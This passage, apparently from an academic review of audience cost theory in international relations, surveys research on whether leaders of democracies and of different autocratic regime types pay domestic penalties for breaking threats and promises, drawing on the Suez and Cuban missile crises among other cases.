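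If Weeks was right, threats by party-based regimes, military regimes, dynastic monarchies and the mixed group should be about as believable as threats by established democracies. Threats by personalist rulers and nondynastic monarchs should be less believable, because no one at home could punish these leaders for backing down. Threats by new regimes should also be less believable, because foreigners could not tell whether anyone would punish their leaders.

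### The results

Like Schultz, Weeks measured how often targets reciprocated with military action. Her sample contained 1,582 militarized disputes between 1946 and 1999. She used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a dispute changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and controlled for military power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake.

She reproduced the earlier finding that targets reciprocated less often against democracies when she grouped all autocracies together, but the democratic advantage over most types disappeared when she separated them. In a typical dispute over policy, the estimated chance of reciprocation was about 27 percent if the initiator was an established democracy, a party-based regime, a dynastic monarchy or a member of the mixed group. It was 37 percent for a military regime, 44 percent for a new democracy and 48 percent for a personalist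 regime. Targets were also significantly more likely to resist nondemocratic interregna. Nondynastic monarchies seemed to meet more resistance too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Weeks found that among autocracies, a country's score on the usual democracy scale did not predict how targets responded, which suggests that "personalist" is not just another word for very undemocratic. Her results also held when she controlled for economic development and the target's regime, and when she left out states with many disputes, such as the Soviet Union, China, Iraq, Israel and the United States.

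The finding challenges Schultz's theory, which relies on a vocal opposition. Party-based autocracies usually ban public opposition, yet their threats worked as well as those of democracies. Weeks's results therefore mean that threats can be believable without public opposition. Schultz could still be right about democracies, since an opposition party might make a threat believable in one country and a powerful politburo might do so in another.

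Other parts of the evidence are weaker than Weeks's main conclusion implies. She found no significant difference between democracies and several types of autocracy, but this doesn't show that they are equal. The estimate for military regimes lies about halfway between those for democracies and personalist regimes, and the data are consistent with military regimes doing as well as democracies or clearly worse. Before Weeks added controls, the mixed group had the lowest reciprocation rate. It accounted for 205 of the disputes, and its members had little in common except that Geddes had not classified them. Weeks had no reason to expect its leaders to be unusually powerful, but her theory doesn't explain why their threats did best.

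Personalist rulers might also meet more resistance because rival states think they are reluctant to fight. A dictator who depends on the army to stay in power may not want to send it abroad. Weeks replied that such a dictator also has less reason to worry about casualties, since neither the public nor the elite can easily punish him for them. Both arguments are plausible, and the reciprocation data cannot show which matters more.

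The test also uses regime type as a proxy for a penalty that no one measured. In *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals*, Uzonyi, Souva and Golder (2012) tried to capture the penalty more closely by specifying which domestic institutions are needed to produce it, and called the result a state's "audience cost capacity". Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco later objected that no one had directly tested whether institutions and audience costs are related, because researchers had no measure of audience costs that was independent of regime type. Downes and Sechser separately questioned what the dispute records show.

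### Which autocracies start conflicts

If insiders can punish a leader for a failed threat, they may also be able to restrain him from making one. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, reported earlier findings that party-based regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist ones more prone to conflict. Weeks's explanation, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), considers what insiders want as well as whether they can remove the leader. She argued that civilian officials are more skeptical about using force than the officers in a junta. A personalist ruler has no one to restrain him, and the qualities that help him gain such power also tend to make him more willing to use force.

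Weeks used new measures of regime type and found that civilian regimes with a powerful elite audience were no more belligerent overall than democracies. She extended this work in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), which Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) discussed at length in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. The book divides autocracies by whether insiders can remove the leader and whether the regime is civilian or military. Civilians who answer to other civilians run a "machine", and officers who answer to other officers form a "junta". An unconstrained ruler is a "boss" if he is civilian and a "strongman" if he comes from the military.

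Bosses and strongmen started significantly more militarized disputes than machines or democracies did, were more likely to lose them, and were far more likely to stay in office after a defeat. Juntas also started more disputes than machines or democracies, but their leaders lost office after a defeat about as often as leaders of those regimes. Having an audience therefore does not guarantee caution if the audience is comfortable with war.

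Audience costs alone do not imply these results. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco point out that audience costs could raise or lower the number of disputes. A leader who would be punished severely for backing down may avoid a confrontation if he expects the other side to stand firm. But the same punishment makes his threats more effective, which gives him a reason to start one. To explain why machines start few disputes, Weeks must also claim that civilian insiders dislike the risks of war.

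Alexander Downes thought that Weeks's categories left out an important kind of regime, in which a civilian leader answers to the military. He discussed Imperial Japan, Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, and Egypt before the Six-Day War of 1967. In such a regime, the army may threaten to remove a leader who resists its aggressive plans, or may commit the country to a conflict without clear approval. Alex Weisiger, another reviewer, suggested that communist ideology might explain some of what Weeks attributed to institutions. This is a difficulty for her argument because several of the best-known party-based regimes were communist.

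### Which autocracies cooperate

Cooperation between states is more direct evidence about promises than threats and wars are. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez identified three features that help democracies make credible commitments: their leaders are accountable, they cannot change policy easily, and outsiders can observe how they make decisions. Among autocracies, party-based regimes resemble democracies most in these respects. Mattes and Rodríguez found that these regimes cooperated more with other states than military or personalist regimes did.

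Two governments may cooperate for years because it suits them both, so a record of cooperation does not show whether either would keep a promise if its interests changed. Treaty compliance is a closer test, although governments also tend to sign treaties that they already intend to obey. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, partly addressed this problem by analyzing the decisions to sign and to comply together. She concluded that earlier evidence of a democratic advantage in credibility may have come from classifying autocracies too crudely.

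In Chyzh's study, the only autocracies that seemed to lack the necessary constraints were those she classified as "bossism", in which one person dominates the ruling party. This suggests that foreign governments need to know whether a ruling party's other leaders can still act against the top leader, not just whether the party exists.

### Punishing a broken word or a failed policy

Khrushchev's fall shows that Soviet insiders could remove their leader, but it is much less clear that they would have removed him for breaking his word. He withdrew the missiles from Cuba in 1962 and stayed in office for almost two more years. His colleagues may have counted the withdrawal against him when they removed him, but they could also have objected to the risk he took by sending the missiles. Fear of punishment for taking such a risk gives a leader a reason to avoid it, but only fear of punishment for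 retreating would make him stand firm once he had taken it.

The Argentine case is also ambiguous. General Leopoldo Galtieri seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and his fellow officers forced him out days after Argentina surrendered to Britain in June. They punished him for losing a war, which is different from backing down from a threat. Rivals in the junta had replaced his predecessor, Roberto Viola, in December 1981, before the Falklands crisis began. Both removals show that Argentine officers were willing to dismiss a president, but not that they would have done so because he had gone back on a public commitment.

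Weeks's statistics cannot separate the two motives either. If insiders care only about results, a leader who answers to them will avoid disputes he expects to lose, as Weeks found constrained autocrats do. He will choose weak or hesitant targets, which will often give way without a military response. His reciprocation rate will therefore be low even though no one at home would punish him for a broken threat as such. Weeks's controls for military power reduce this problem, but they cannot capture everything a leader knows about his opponent's resolve.

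For threats, this ambiguity may not matter much. A leader who threatens and then retreats has usually also failed to get what he wanted, so insiders who punish failure will punish him too. But a leader who breaks a pledge of restraint may get what he wanted. For example, he might promise not to build a certain weapon, then build it in secret and gain an advantage over his rival. His colleagues would be angry if they cared about their country's word, but they might congratulate him if they cared about results.

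Elite audiences may be better able than voters to detect a secret breach. A breach can stay hidden from the public for years, but it is hard to run a large weapons program without senior officials knowing. A politburo could therefore punish a breach that voters would never have heard about, but it would have little reason to if its own members had approved the program. An elite audience binds a leader to a pledge of restraint only if some of its members have their own interest in keeping it, for example because they fear the other side's response to a breach.

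Insiders may even punish a leader for keeping his promise. The military audiences that Downes described could turn against a civilian leader who held back a weapon or abandoned a plan for war. Weeks suggested that leaders could be punished at home for breaking peaceful promises, such as not to invade a neighbour. But her test covered threats and uses of force, and she left the credibility of treaty promises for later research.

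### What outsiders need to know

Weeks described her visibility condition as "quite undemanding" because a rival state only has to know that the leader faces a real chance of punishment. It does not need to know what his colleagues think of a particular policy, just as no one needs to read opinion polls to know that an American president can lose an election. She therefore thought foreign governments could know enough about politburos, even though these meet in secret and foreign governments have often misjudged what was happening inside them.

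The Soviet case supports this answer up to a point. In May 1963 the London *Times* reported that Khrushchev was going to keep his job, and 17 months later he lost it. The plotters hid their plans from Khrushchev himself, so outsiders had little chance of predicting the date. But they could tell from the earlier reports that his position was insecure, and they could also tell that Kim Il Sung's position was secure.

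To judge a particular promise, though, a foreign government needs to know how much breaking it would raise the leader's risk of losing office. Suppose the government estimates that he has a 10 percent chance of losing office in any year. His colleagues give him no reason to keep the promise if a breach would leave that chance unchanged, but a strong reason if a breach would raise it to 25 percent. The government cannot infer this 15-point difference from evidence that he is insecure.

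Weeks avoided this difficulty by assuming that elites generally dislike leaders who bluff. If every elite audience does, a foreign government can infer the extra 15 points just from knowing that such an audience exists. The visibility condition is therefore easy to meet only if the second condition holds, and she had the least evidence for the second. Her answer works reasonably well for threats, because almost any audience would see backing down as failure. For a promise not to do something, foreigners would also have to know whether powerful people in the regime wanted the leader to keep it.

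In a democracy, polls, legislative votes and opposition speeches give foreign governments some idea of who would object if a president abandoned an agreement. Officials in an autocracy may have equally strong views, but they seldom make them public. So even if a party-based regime and a democracy punish broken promises equally, the democracy's promises may be easier to believe.

Outsiders also have to notice when a regime changes type. A coup is obvious, but a leader can gradually take control of appointments and the security services while the party's committees keep meeting. Weeks generally classified China after 1976 as a machine, and Reiter inferred from this that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. That inference depends on the classification, which scholars have since questioned for China under Xi Jinping.

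## 2007 to 2023: experiments, archives and corrected data

Schultz and Weeks both inferred from the behaviour of rival states that domestic audiences punish leaders for backing down, but neither had observed that punishment. From 2007 onwards, researchers looked for it directly, first by asking citizens to judge hypothetical leaders and then by reading the records of real crises. Others re-examined the dispute data to see whether it could support Schultz's and Weeks's conclusions.

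### Asking citizens

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz randomly assigned American adults to read one of two stories about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to push the invaders back with American troops but then sent none. Because assignment was random and the invader won in both versions, a difference in opinion between the groups could be attributed to the empty threat.

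Among more than a thousand participants in the main experiment, 49 percent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat and 33 percent disapproved of the one who stayed out. Tomz treated this 16-point gap as a measure of the audience cost. The gap was larger if the president had also made a show of force before backing down. Participants who explained their disapproval tended to mention the president's inconsistency, the damage to credibility or his general incompetence.

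This is good evidence against Walt's suggestion that voters might reward a leader for having tried, but weaker evidence that real leaders have much to fear. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, suspect that the survey draws more attention to the broken threat than news coverage would. A participant reads about the threat and the retreat within a minute or two, whereas a voter may hear of them weeks apart and among other news.

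A real president can also explain why he backed down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the effect of such an explanation in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), telling some participants that the president had backed down because of new information. This explanation greatly reduced the penalty, while partisanship made little difference. According to an early draft that Snyder and Borghard cite, audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis.

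Presidents usually know more about a crisis than voters do, so they can often find a reason for backing down, and sometimes it is true. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after realizing that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. A leader who wanted to abandon a pledge of restraint could just as easily cite secret intelligence that the rival had cheated first.

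### Punishing the retreat or the threat

The president who bluffed in Tomz's experiment differed from the other president both in breaking his word and in having threatened to go to war. Some citizens might have disapproved of the threat even if he had followed through. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), therefore added a president who makes the threat and carries it out. This let them separate an inconsistency cost, the disapproval a leader faces for saying one thing and doing another, from a belligerence cost, the disapproval he faces for threatening force at all.

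Suppose that 60 percent of citizens approve of a president who stays out, 52 percent approve of one who threatens and fights, and 44 percent approve of one who threatens and backs down. Tomz's comparison would give an audience cost of 16 points. Kertzer and Brutger would divide this into a belligerence cost of 8 points and an inconsistency cost of 8 points. Once the president makes the threat, he has lost the 8 points for belligerence whatever he does next, so only the inconsistency cost gives him a reason to carry it out.

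Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that hawks tended to punish the president for backing down, while doves tended to punish him for making the threat. Two presidents of the same country could therefore face different penalties for the same bluff if they relied on different voters.

The experiments separate the two costs imperfectly, because the president who follows through also takes the country into a war, and participants may have been judging the war. The distinction still matters for promises. A pledge of restraint threatens nobody, so a leader who breaks one faces no belligerence cost for having made it. Of the two costs, only the inconsistency cost could apply to a broken promise, and later experiments tested directly whether it does.

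William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis, in *What Is the Mechanism Underlying Audience Costs?* (2019), pointed out that citizens may disapprove of a president whose threat fails to stop an invasion because he looks incompetent. Their experiment, designed to separate the possible motives, suggested that perceived incompetence explained much of the disapproval that others had attributed to inconsistency. That result fits Smith's model, in which voters replace a leader who seems incompetent, better than Fearon's idea that voters are defending their country's honour.

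All these experiments are compatible with a leader losing some approval when his bluff fails. It is much less certain how much of that loss is punishment for breaking his word, which is the part that should make a later pledge believable.

### Searching the historical record

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an autocracy. They counted only punishment for the broken threat itself, not for an unpopular policy. The most convincing example would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use force. They found no clear case of this kind, although they chose the crises that seemed most favourable to the theory.

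The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), a study of about a dozen crises between great powers. He found little evidence that the mechanism was crucial in any of them, and had trouble finding one in which it mattered much at all.

One of Snyder and Borghard's explanations is that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap them. They cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Leaders usually left the time, place or method vague. President Eisenhower's administration, for example, said it would answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Leaders in a crisis want to learn how far the opponent will go before they commit themselves to war.

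A vague threat also leaves room for a modest response. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. After American officials discovered the missiles, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out that the administration had promised to act but had not said how. He suggested that surveillance, a naval blockade and a clearer warning against launching the missiles could count as acting.

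Snyder and Borghard also argue that citizens care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches the leader's earlier words. President Carter threatened military action in April 1980 to free American hostages in Iran, abandoned a rescue attempt a week later, and lost the election that November. The public was punishing him for being weak and ineffective, and would probably have done so even if he had made no threat. By March, before the threat, 60 percent of Americans already wanted stronger action, and after the failed rescue, 65 percent thought he should have tried it sooner.

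For the same reason, a leader may gain little by keeping quiet. Citizens worry about their country's honour when a rival challenges it, whether or not their leader has promised to respond. Nine days before Carter made his explicit threat, 71 percent of Americans agreed that Iran was making the United States look weak and helpless. Schelling had made the same point about the game of chicken, in which a player loses face by publicly declining an invitation to play.

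Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter had failed to match his threats with actions, but they acknowledge that pollsters never asked that exact question. The polls show that Americans wanted a tougher policy, but not how much more popular Carter would have been if he had wanted the same policy and never made the threat.

### The Suez ultimatum

The Suez crisis of 1956 is Snyder and Borghard's clearest example of a democratic government that issued an ultimatum and did not enforce it. On 26 July Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had operated. Prime ministers Anthony Eden of Britain and Guy Mollet of France wanted to take the canal back. They secretly agreed with Israel that it would invade Egypt to give them a pretext to intervene.

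Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France then told both armies to withdraw ten miles from the canal within 12 hours, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene otherwise in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance". Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, but after several days their troops held only a small area at the northern end of the canal. The United States threatened to deny Britain credit and access to dollars when the pound was already in trouble. On 6 November Britain and France began to withdraw.

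If citizens punish leaders simply for breaking threats, they should have punished Eden. But a few days after the withdrawal began, 53 percent of Britons said they agreed with how he had handled the situation. In December, 53 percent thought Britain had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34 percent thought it should have fought on. Before the withdrawal, more Britons had opposed using force than supported it. In September, 34 percent supported an ultimatum backed by troops and 49 percent opposed it. On 1 and 2 November, after the bombing had started, 37 percent thought military action was right and 44 percent thought it was wrong.

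Eden resigned in January 1957. He was seriously ill, although some hawks in his Conservative Party may also have encouraged him to go. A cabinet colleague replaced him, and the party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29 percent in July 1956 to 39 percent the following March. French hawks had little reason to blame him for the retreat from Suez, because he had wanted to continue but Britain had stopped.

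Eden's critics objected mainly to the policy. The opposition Labour Party attacked the ultimatum when he issued it, before he gave it up, and later accused him of misjudgement and of lying to parliament about the plan with Israel. Fifteen Conservatives abstained in a confidence vote in December, but they had favoured force from the start.

Snyder and Borghard reject one possible defence of audience cost theory, that Eden escaped punishment because he had at least used some force. Nobody in Britain claimed that the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum, and Tomz's results imply that a token effort should have made the penalty worse. A more serious difficulty with using Suez against the theory is that the United States gave Eden an excuse, since voters could see that Britain's most important ally had forced it to stop. Suez therefore shows that a public can forgive a very conspicuous retreat,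 but not that it would have forgiven Eden without that excuse.

British domestic politics did affect Nasser. His adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser had planned to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war, but changed his mind after seeing film of a huge antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square. Nasser saw that many British voters didn't want Eden to keep his word, whereas Fearon's theory predicts he would have worried that they would make Eden keep it. This supports Schultz's argument that a rival can learn from open opposition which threats are weak.

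### The bluffs that never happen

Schultz had warned in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) that leaders' caution might hide audience costs from historians, because the leaders caught bluffing would mostly be those with little to lose. *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* (Gibler and Hutchison, 2011) quotes his conclusion that "the probability of observing the audience costs depends on their value".

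Suppose there are 100 leaders, of whom 50 would lose 20 points of approval for an empty threat and 50 would lose only 2. The first 50 fear the loss, so only one of them is ever caught bluffing, compared with ten of the others. A historian who studied all eleven cases would find an average loss of less than 4 points. The average for all 100 leaders is 11 points, but the historian's cases include only one of the 50 with the most to lose.

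Clear retreats are rare. Gibler and Hutchison point out that one side backed down in only 123 of the 1,463 disputes in Partell and Palmer's sample, and the initiator did so in just 38. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher, not the leader, decides who bluffs. That is one reason to keep using them even though their scenarios are artificial.

Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders choose their threats carefully but think the reply goes too far. According to the theory, a threat is believable because making it is risky for the leader, so there must be some risk to find. Leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can see what happens to them. Historians can also read what leaders said in private, which could reveal a fear of punishment even if the punishment never came.

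Kennedy's recorded conversations suggest that he feared the consequences of breaking his word over Cuba. On 16 October 1962 he half-joked that he should have said in September that he didn't care about missiles there, because doing nothing after his warning would increase the risks. A week later he and his brother agreed that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. But he also worried about allies and about Khrushchev, and the public had demanded a tougher line on Cuba before his warning. Snyder and Borghard conclude that his fear of breaking his word was real but secondary.

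This method still cannot detect threats that leaders were too afraid to consider, because those would have left no record. Snyder and Borghard also chose crises with clear ultimatums, so they may have selected leaders who, like Eden, were unusually safe from punishment. Their evidence is strong against Fearon's claim that domestic audiences are central to how most crises unfold, but much weaker against the more modest claim that some leaders bluff less because they would be punished for it.

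### What the dispute records counted

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the statistical evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They found that the datasets behind the earlier tests contained few threats. A militarized dispute can begin without a threat, through the seizure of a fishing boat, a clash between border patrols or a surprise attack. If no leader has made a public threat, no audience can punish him for abandoning it, so the case provides no evidence about audience costs.

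Downes and Sechser also argued that reciprocation doesn't measure whether a threat failed. Suppose a state demands that its neighbour remove a garrison from a disputed island. If the neighbour ignores the demand, a researcher would count the threat as a success because there was no military response, even though the garrison stayed. If the neighbour puts its navy on alert but then removes the garrison, the researcher would count the threat as a failure, even though the state got what it demanded.

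They therefore turned to a dataset that Sechser had built to study threats. It covers 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, in which one state demanded that another change what it was doing and warned of force if it refused. The dataset also records whether the target complied. Threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other states.

This result weakens Schultz's finding that targets resist democracies less and Weeks's more detailed 2008 comparison of regimes, because both relied on reciprocation. If reciprocation is a poor measure, Weeks's evidence that some autocracies signal as well as democracies is no more secure than Schultz's evidence that democracies signal better. Weeks's theory might still be correct, but its strongest statistical support depends on this measure.

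Compliance is also a flawed measure of whether a target believes a threat, because a target may fully expect an attack and still refuse. Snyder and Borghard suggest that Saddam Hussein in 2003 and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic in 1999 resisted American demands because they had too much to lose by giving in. The Taliban may have been unable to meet the 2001 demand to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders. If democracies tend to make larger demands than autocracies, their threats could be more believable and yet succeed no more often.

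Sechser's data also leave out deterrent threats, which warn a state not to start something. In the hostage crisis, Iran ignored Carter's threats to use force unless it released the hostages, but his warnings against harming them or putting them on trial seem to have worked. Carter faced the same voters when he made both kinds of threat. Downes and Sechser's result is therefore evidence against a democratic advantage in forcing other states to change course, but it does not show whether democracies are better at deterring them.

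### Choosing what to fight about

Gibler and Hutchison explain the earlier findings differently. They accept that audience costs can make a threat believable, and treat Kennedy's televised speech on Cuba as one of the clearest examples. But they argue that citizens will punish a retreat only if they care about the issue, and that democracies face different issues from autocracies.

Most democracies have settled borders and peaceful neighbours, so they have few disputes over territory. States care so much about territory that they tend to respond with force when someone challenges it, however credible the challenger is. An autocracy surrounded by disputed borders cannot easily avoid such confrontations. Democratic leaders have more freedom to choose disputes that their voters will support and that their opponents can lose without serious harm. Targets might therefore resist democracies less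 often even if democratic threats were no more credible than those of other states.

Gibler and Hutchison tested this by re-estimating Schultz's results with disputes from 1816 to 2001. Targets were much more likely to reciprocate when the issue was territory. In those disputes, democratic challengers did no better than others and often did worse. In records of individual incidents from 1993 to 2001, territorial disputes also involved more incidents and more escalation, and challengers were more often forced to back down.

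Schultz had acknowledged that careful selection of targets might explain his result, and territory is a plausible way for that to happen. Gibler and Hutchison still expect a democratic leader to have a strong advantage when he can choose an issue that has public support, so their study does not refute the idea that democracies can signal well. But that advantage depends on the public's view of the issue, so a foreign government could not infer it from regime type alone. Gibler and Hutchison's tests also share some of the problems that Downes and Sechser found in data on reciprocation.

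### Estimating each country's penalty

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to infer each country's audience cost from its behaviour, whereas most earlier statistical work had assumed that democracies have high audience costs and then looked for the effects. In their model, two countries are at peace, in a crisis or at war. Every month, each chooses a peaceful, threatening or warlike action without knowing what the other will choose. The more hostile choice determines whether the next month brings peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates during a dispute while its opponent does not.

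Both countries consider the future as well as the current month. A government may accept the penalty for backing down if it expects a long peace afterwards, but not if it expects another crisis soon. It may also avoid starting a dispute because it expects to have to back down. The model therefore allows for the selection problem that Schultz described, since a country's decision to avoid a dispute is evidence about its audience costs.

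Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then estimated the audience costs that would make the actual record most likely if governments behaved as the model assumes. They used monthly data from 1993 to 2007 on 179 pairs of countries that had been in at least one dispute. The pairs were at peace about 95 percent of the time. After a month of crisis, they returned to peace in 72 percent of cases, stayed in crisis in 20 percent and went to war in 9 percent.

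Every country in the sample appeared to lose something by backing down, although the method could also have shown a gain. Democracies had higher audience costs on average than autocracies or countries in between. But the rank correlation between a country's democracy score and its audience cost was only 0.18, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 that they had no general relationship. Turkmenistan and Belarus, both autocracies, had substantial audience costs. South Korea's were low for an advanced democracy and similar to North Korea's.

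The differences among autocracies give Weeks some support that does not depend on reciprocation. Autocrats with no legal provision for their removal had the lowest audience costs of all. Civilian regimes with a powerful elite audience seemed to have slightly higher audience costs than democracies, though the difference could have been due to chance. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also conclude that a free press can greatly increase audience costs, as Slantchev's model predicts, but press freedom on its own was only weakly correlated with their estimates.

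Democracies with more rivals, including India and Israel, tended to have lower audience costs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters who live with a dangerous enemy give their leader more freedom to avoid a damaging war. On average, democracies with rivals had roughly the same audience costs as autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader, a group that included China in these years. Audience costs may therefore constrain leaders least when they deal with rivals, the countries that most need to believe them.

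Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also used the model to examine whether audience costs cause conflict. When they raised one country's audience cost, that country became more likely to start disputes in 81 percent of cases, because it could expect to stand firm and its opponent to give way. But the opponent became less likely to start one in 84 percent of cases. The effect on the opponent was usually stronger, and the pair spent more time at peace in 65 percent of cases.

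These estimates depend on the model being roughly right, and many are based on only a handful of disputes. They measure whatever a country loses by backing down first, which might include damage to its reputation abroad as well as anger at home. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco say that their figures cannot be compared with the approval ratings in surveys. Their study is the best statistical evidence that backing down carries a penalty and that democracy is a poor predictor of its size, but it doesn't show that voters impose that penalty.

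### What foreign governments believe

Weeks thought that foreign governments could easily tell whether a leader might be punished at home. Snyder and Borghard doubted that autocrats usually consider whether an opposing leader would face such punishment. Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to its character rather than to the pressures on it. A leader who thinks this way will pay little attention to whether voters in another country would punish a retreat.

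Khrushchev knew that Kennedy had domestic critics, but he wrongly expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any discovery of the missiles until after the congressional elections in November 1962. He went ahead even though his foreign minister warned him that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States. Mao Zedong seems to have misunderstood Indian politics during the border dispute that led to war between China and India in the same year. Some scholars argue that he took criticism of China in India's free press as a sign that the Indian government supported rebels in Tibet.

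Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested observers' beliefs more systematically in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021). They described imaginary countries in a dispute and asked participants which was more likely to stand firm. They randomly varied features of each country, including its regime type, military strength, interest in the dispute, past behaviour and current signals. By comparing the answers, they could estimate how much each feature affected participants' judgements.

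Participants from the American public relied heavily on a country's strength, stakes, signals and past behavior to judge whether it would stand firm. They rated democracies as less likely to do so than autocracies. A smaller group of current and former members of Israel's parliament also thought democracies were less resolute. *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War* (2023), by the same three scholars, examines these perceptions separately for crises and wars, since a state that seems likely to win a war may still seem reluctant to start one.

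This is the opposite of what Fearon's hypothesis about democracies predicts, and closer to the old fear that voters make a government timid. All the participants lived in democracies, however, so officials in Beijing might answer differently. An observer could also think democracies less resolute in general and still take a public threat by a democracy more seriously than the same threat by an autocracy. A full test of Fearon's argument would have to measure how much the threat itself changed the observer's mind.

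The question about standing firm also does not cover every kind of pledge. A foreign government might think that a democracy's voters would stop it from fighting, and so trust its promise not to attack. Or it might think that voters care little about either kind of pledge, and disregard the voters. If it judges as these participants did, it will look first at a country's interests and past conduct, and will not find the country's threats more credible just because the country is a democracy.

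## 1996 to 2025: whether leaders pay for broken promises

A leader can break his word by acting as well as by failing to act. In his first inaugural address, in March 1861, Abraham Lincoln declared that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. In a letter in late April, after Southern forces had bombarded Fort Sumter, he still denied that he meant to invade. By the end of June he was planning an attack on the Southern army at Manassas, Virginia, which his troops carried out in July. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) use his case in *Backing Out or Backing In?* to point out a gap in the research. If citizens dislike leaders whose actions contradict their words, they should punish a broken promise of peace as well as an empty threat. Yet almost everyone who had tested audience costs had studied threats.

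### When a leader would keep a pledge of restraint

A simple condition shows what an audience has to do to make such a pledge believable. Let *g* be what a leader gains by breaking it, such as a military advantage over a rival. Let *q* be the chance that his audience learns of the breach, and *a* the cost it then imposes on him. If he keeps the pledge, he neither gains nor loses. If he breaks it, he gains *g* and can expect to lose *q* × *a*. He will therefore keep it when

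*q* × *a* > *g*.

Suppose breaking a promise is worth 10 to a leader, and his audience would impose a penalty of 30 if it found out. He keeps the promise if the chance of discovery is 50%, because the expected penalty is 15, but breaks it if the chance is 20%, because the expected penalty is then 6.

This simplification treats the gain as certain, although a breach discovered early may gain him nothing, and it counts foreign retaliation only as a reduction in *g*. It also describes a single decision, whereas a leader has to keep a pledge of restraint for as long as it is in force. In the example, an audience with an even chance of discovering a breach restrains him while *g* is below 15, but not if a crisis or a new technology raises *g* to 20.

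For a threat, *q* is close to 1, because everyone can see whether the troops went, so Tomz's model could leave it out.

Promises also differ because *a* can easily be negative. Voters or politburo members may want the leader to break the promise and reward him for doing so. The condition then fails whenever he has anything to gain, and publicity gives him more reason to break the promise, since he benefits more if his audience finds out. He may even announce the breach himself. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

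Trade policy is an example of a low *q*. Guisinger, in *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, observes that voters did little to punish protectionist politicians who broke their promises, arguably because the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) got little attention once it had passed. Voters had more reason to keep track of these promises, which were made to them, than of a promise to a foreign government. Guisinger also expected partisanship to protect President Trump after he had put NAFTA back in the news, because voters were taking their views on trade from their party. Partisanship of this kind lowers *a*, even when greater attention raises *q*.

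### The case for democracies as partners

The argument that democracies make reliable partners began with treaties and alliances. Kurt Gaubatz, in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996), challenged the long-standing view that changeable public opinion makes it hard for democracies to sustain commitments. He found that alliances between democracies had lasted longer than alliances between autocracies or between a democracy and an autocracy. The advantage appeared only when both partners were democratic, so his finding does not show that an autocracy can rely on a democracy.

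Brett Ashley Leeds reached a similar result for cooperation in general. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), she argued that democratic leaders lose more by breaking agreements but also find it harder to adjust when circumstances change. Pairs of democracies cooperated more than mixed pairs, but so did pairs of autocracies.

Others looked for the source of the advantage in particular institutions. Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) emphasizes legislatures. If a legislature takes part in making an agreement, both the government and foreign governments learn early whether there will be enough support to carry it out. Charles Lipson, in *Reliable Partners* (2003), adds that democracies debate policy openly, replace their leaders in an orderly way and bind them with constitutions. In terms of the condition, open debate raises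 *q* and elections can raise *a*. A legislature can instead stop a leader from pursuing *g* at all.

Foreign investors also seem to trust democracies to keep their promises. In *Democratic Governance and Multinational Corporations* (2003), Nathan Jensen found that democracies attracted more foreign investment, and argued that their leaders answer to voters for breaking promises. But unlike a rival government, a foreign company can often sue in the country's courts, and voters may want it to stay and create jobs.

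### New leaders and old promises

Voters who can remove a leader for breaking a promise can also replace him with someone who never made it. Suppose the audience cost of breaking an agreement is 30 for the president who signed it but only 10 for a successor who campaigned against it. If *g* is 10 and *q* is 0.5, the first president keeps the agreement and the successor abandons it. Patell and Guest use the term "type shift problem" for the general difficulty that a government's aims can change after it has signalled them.

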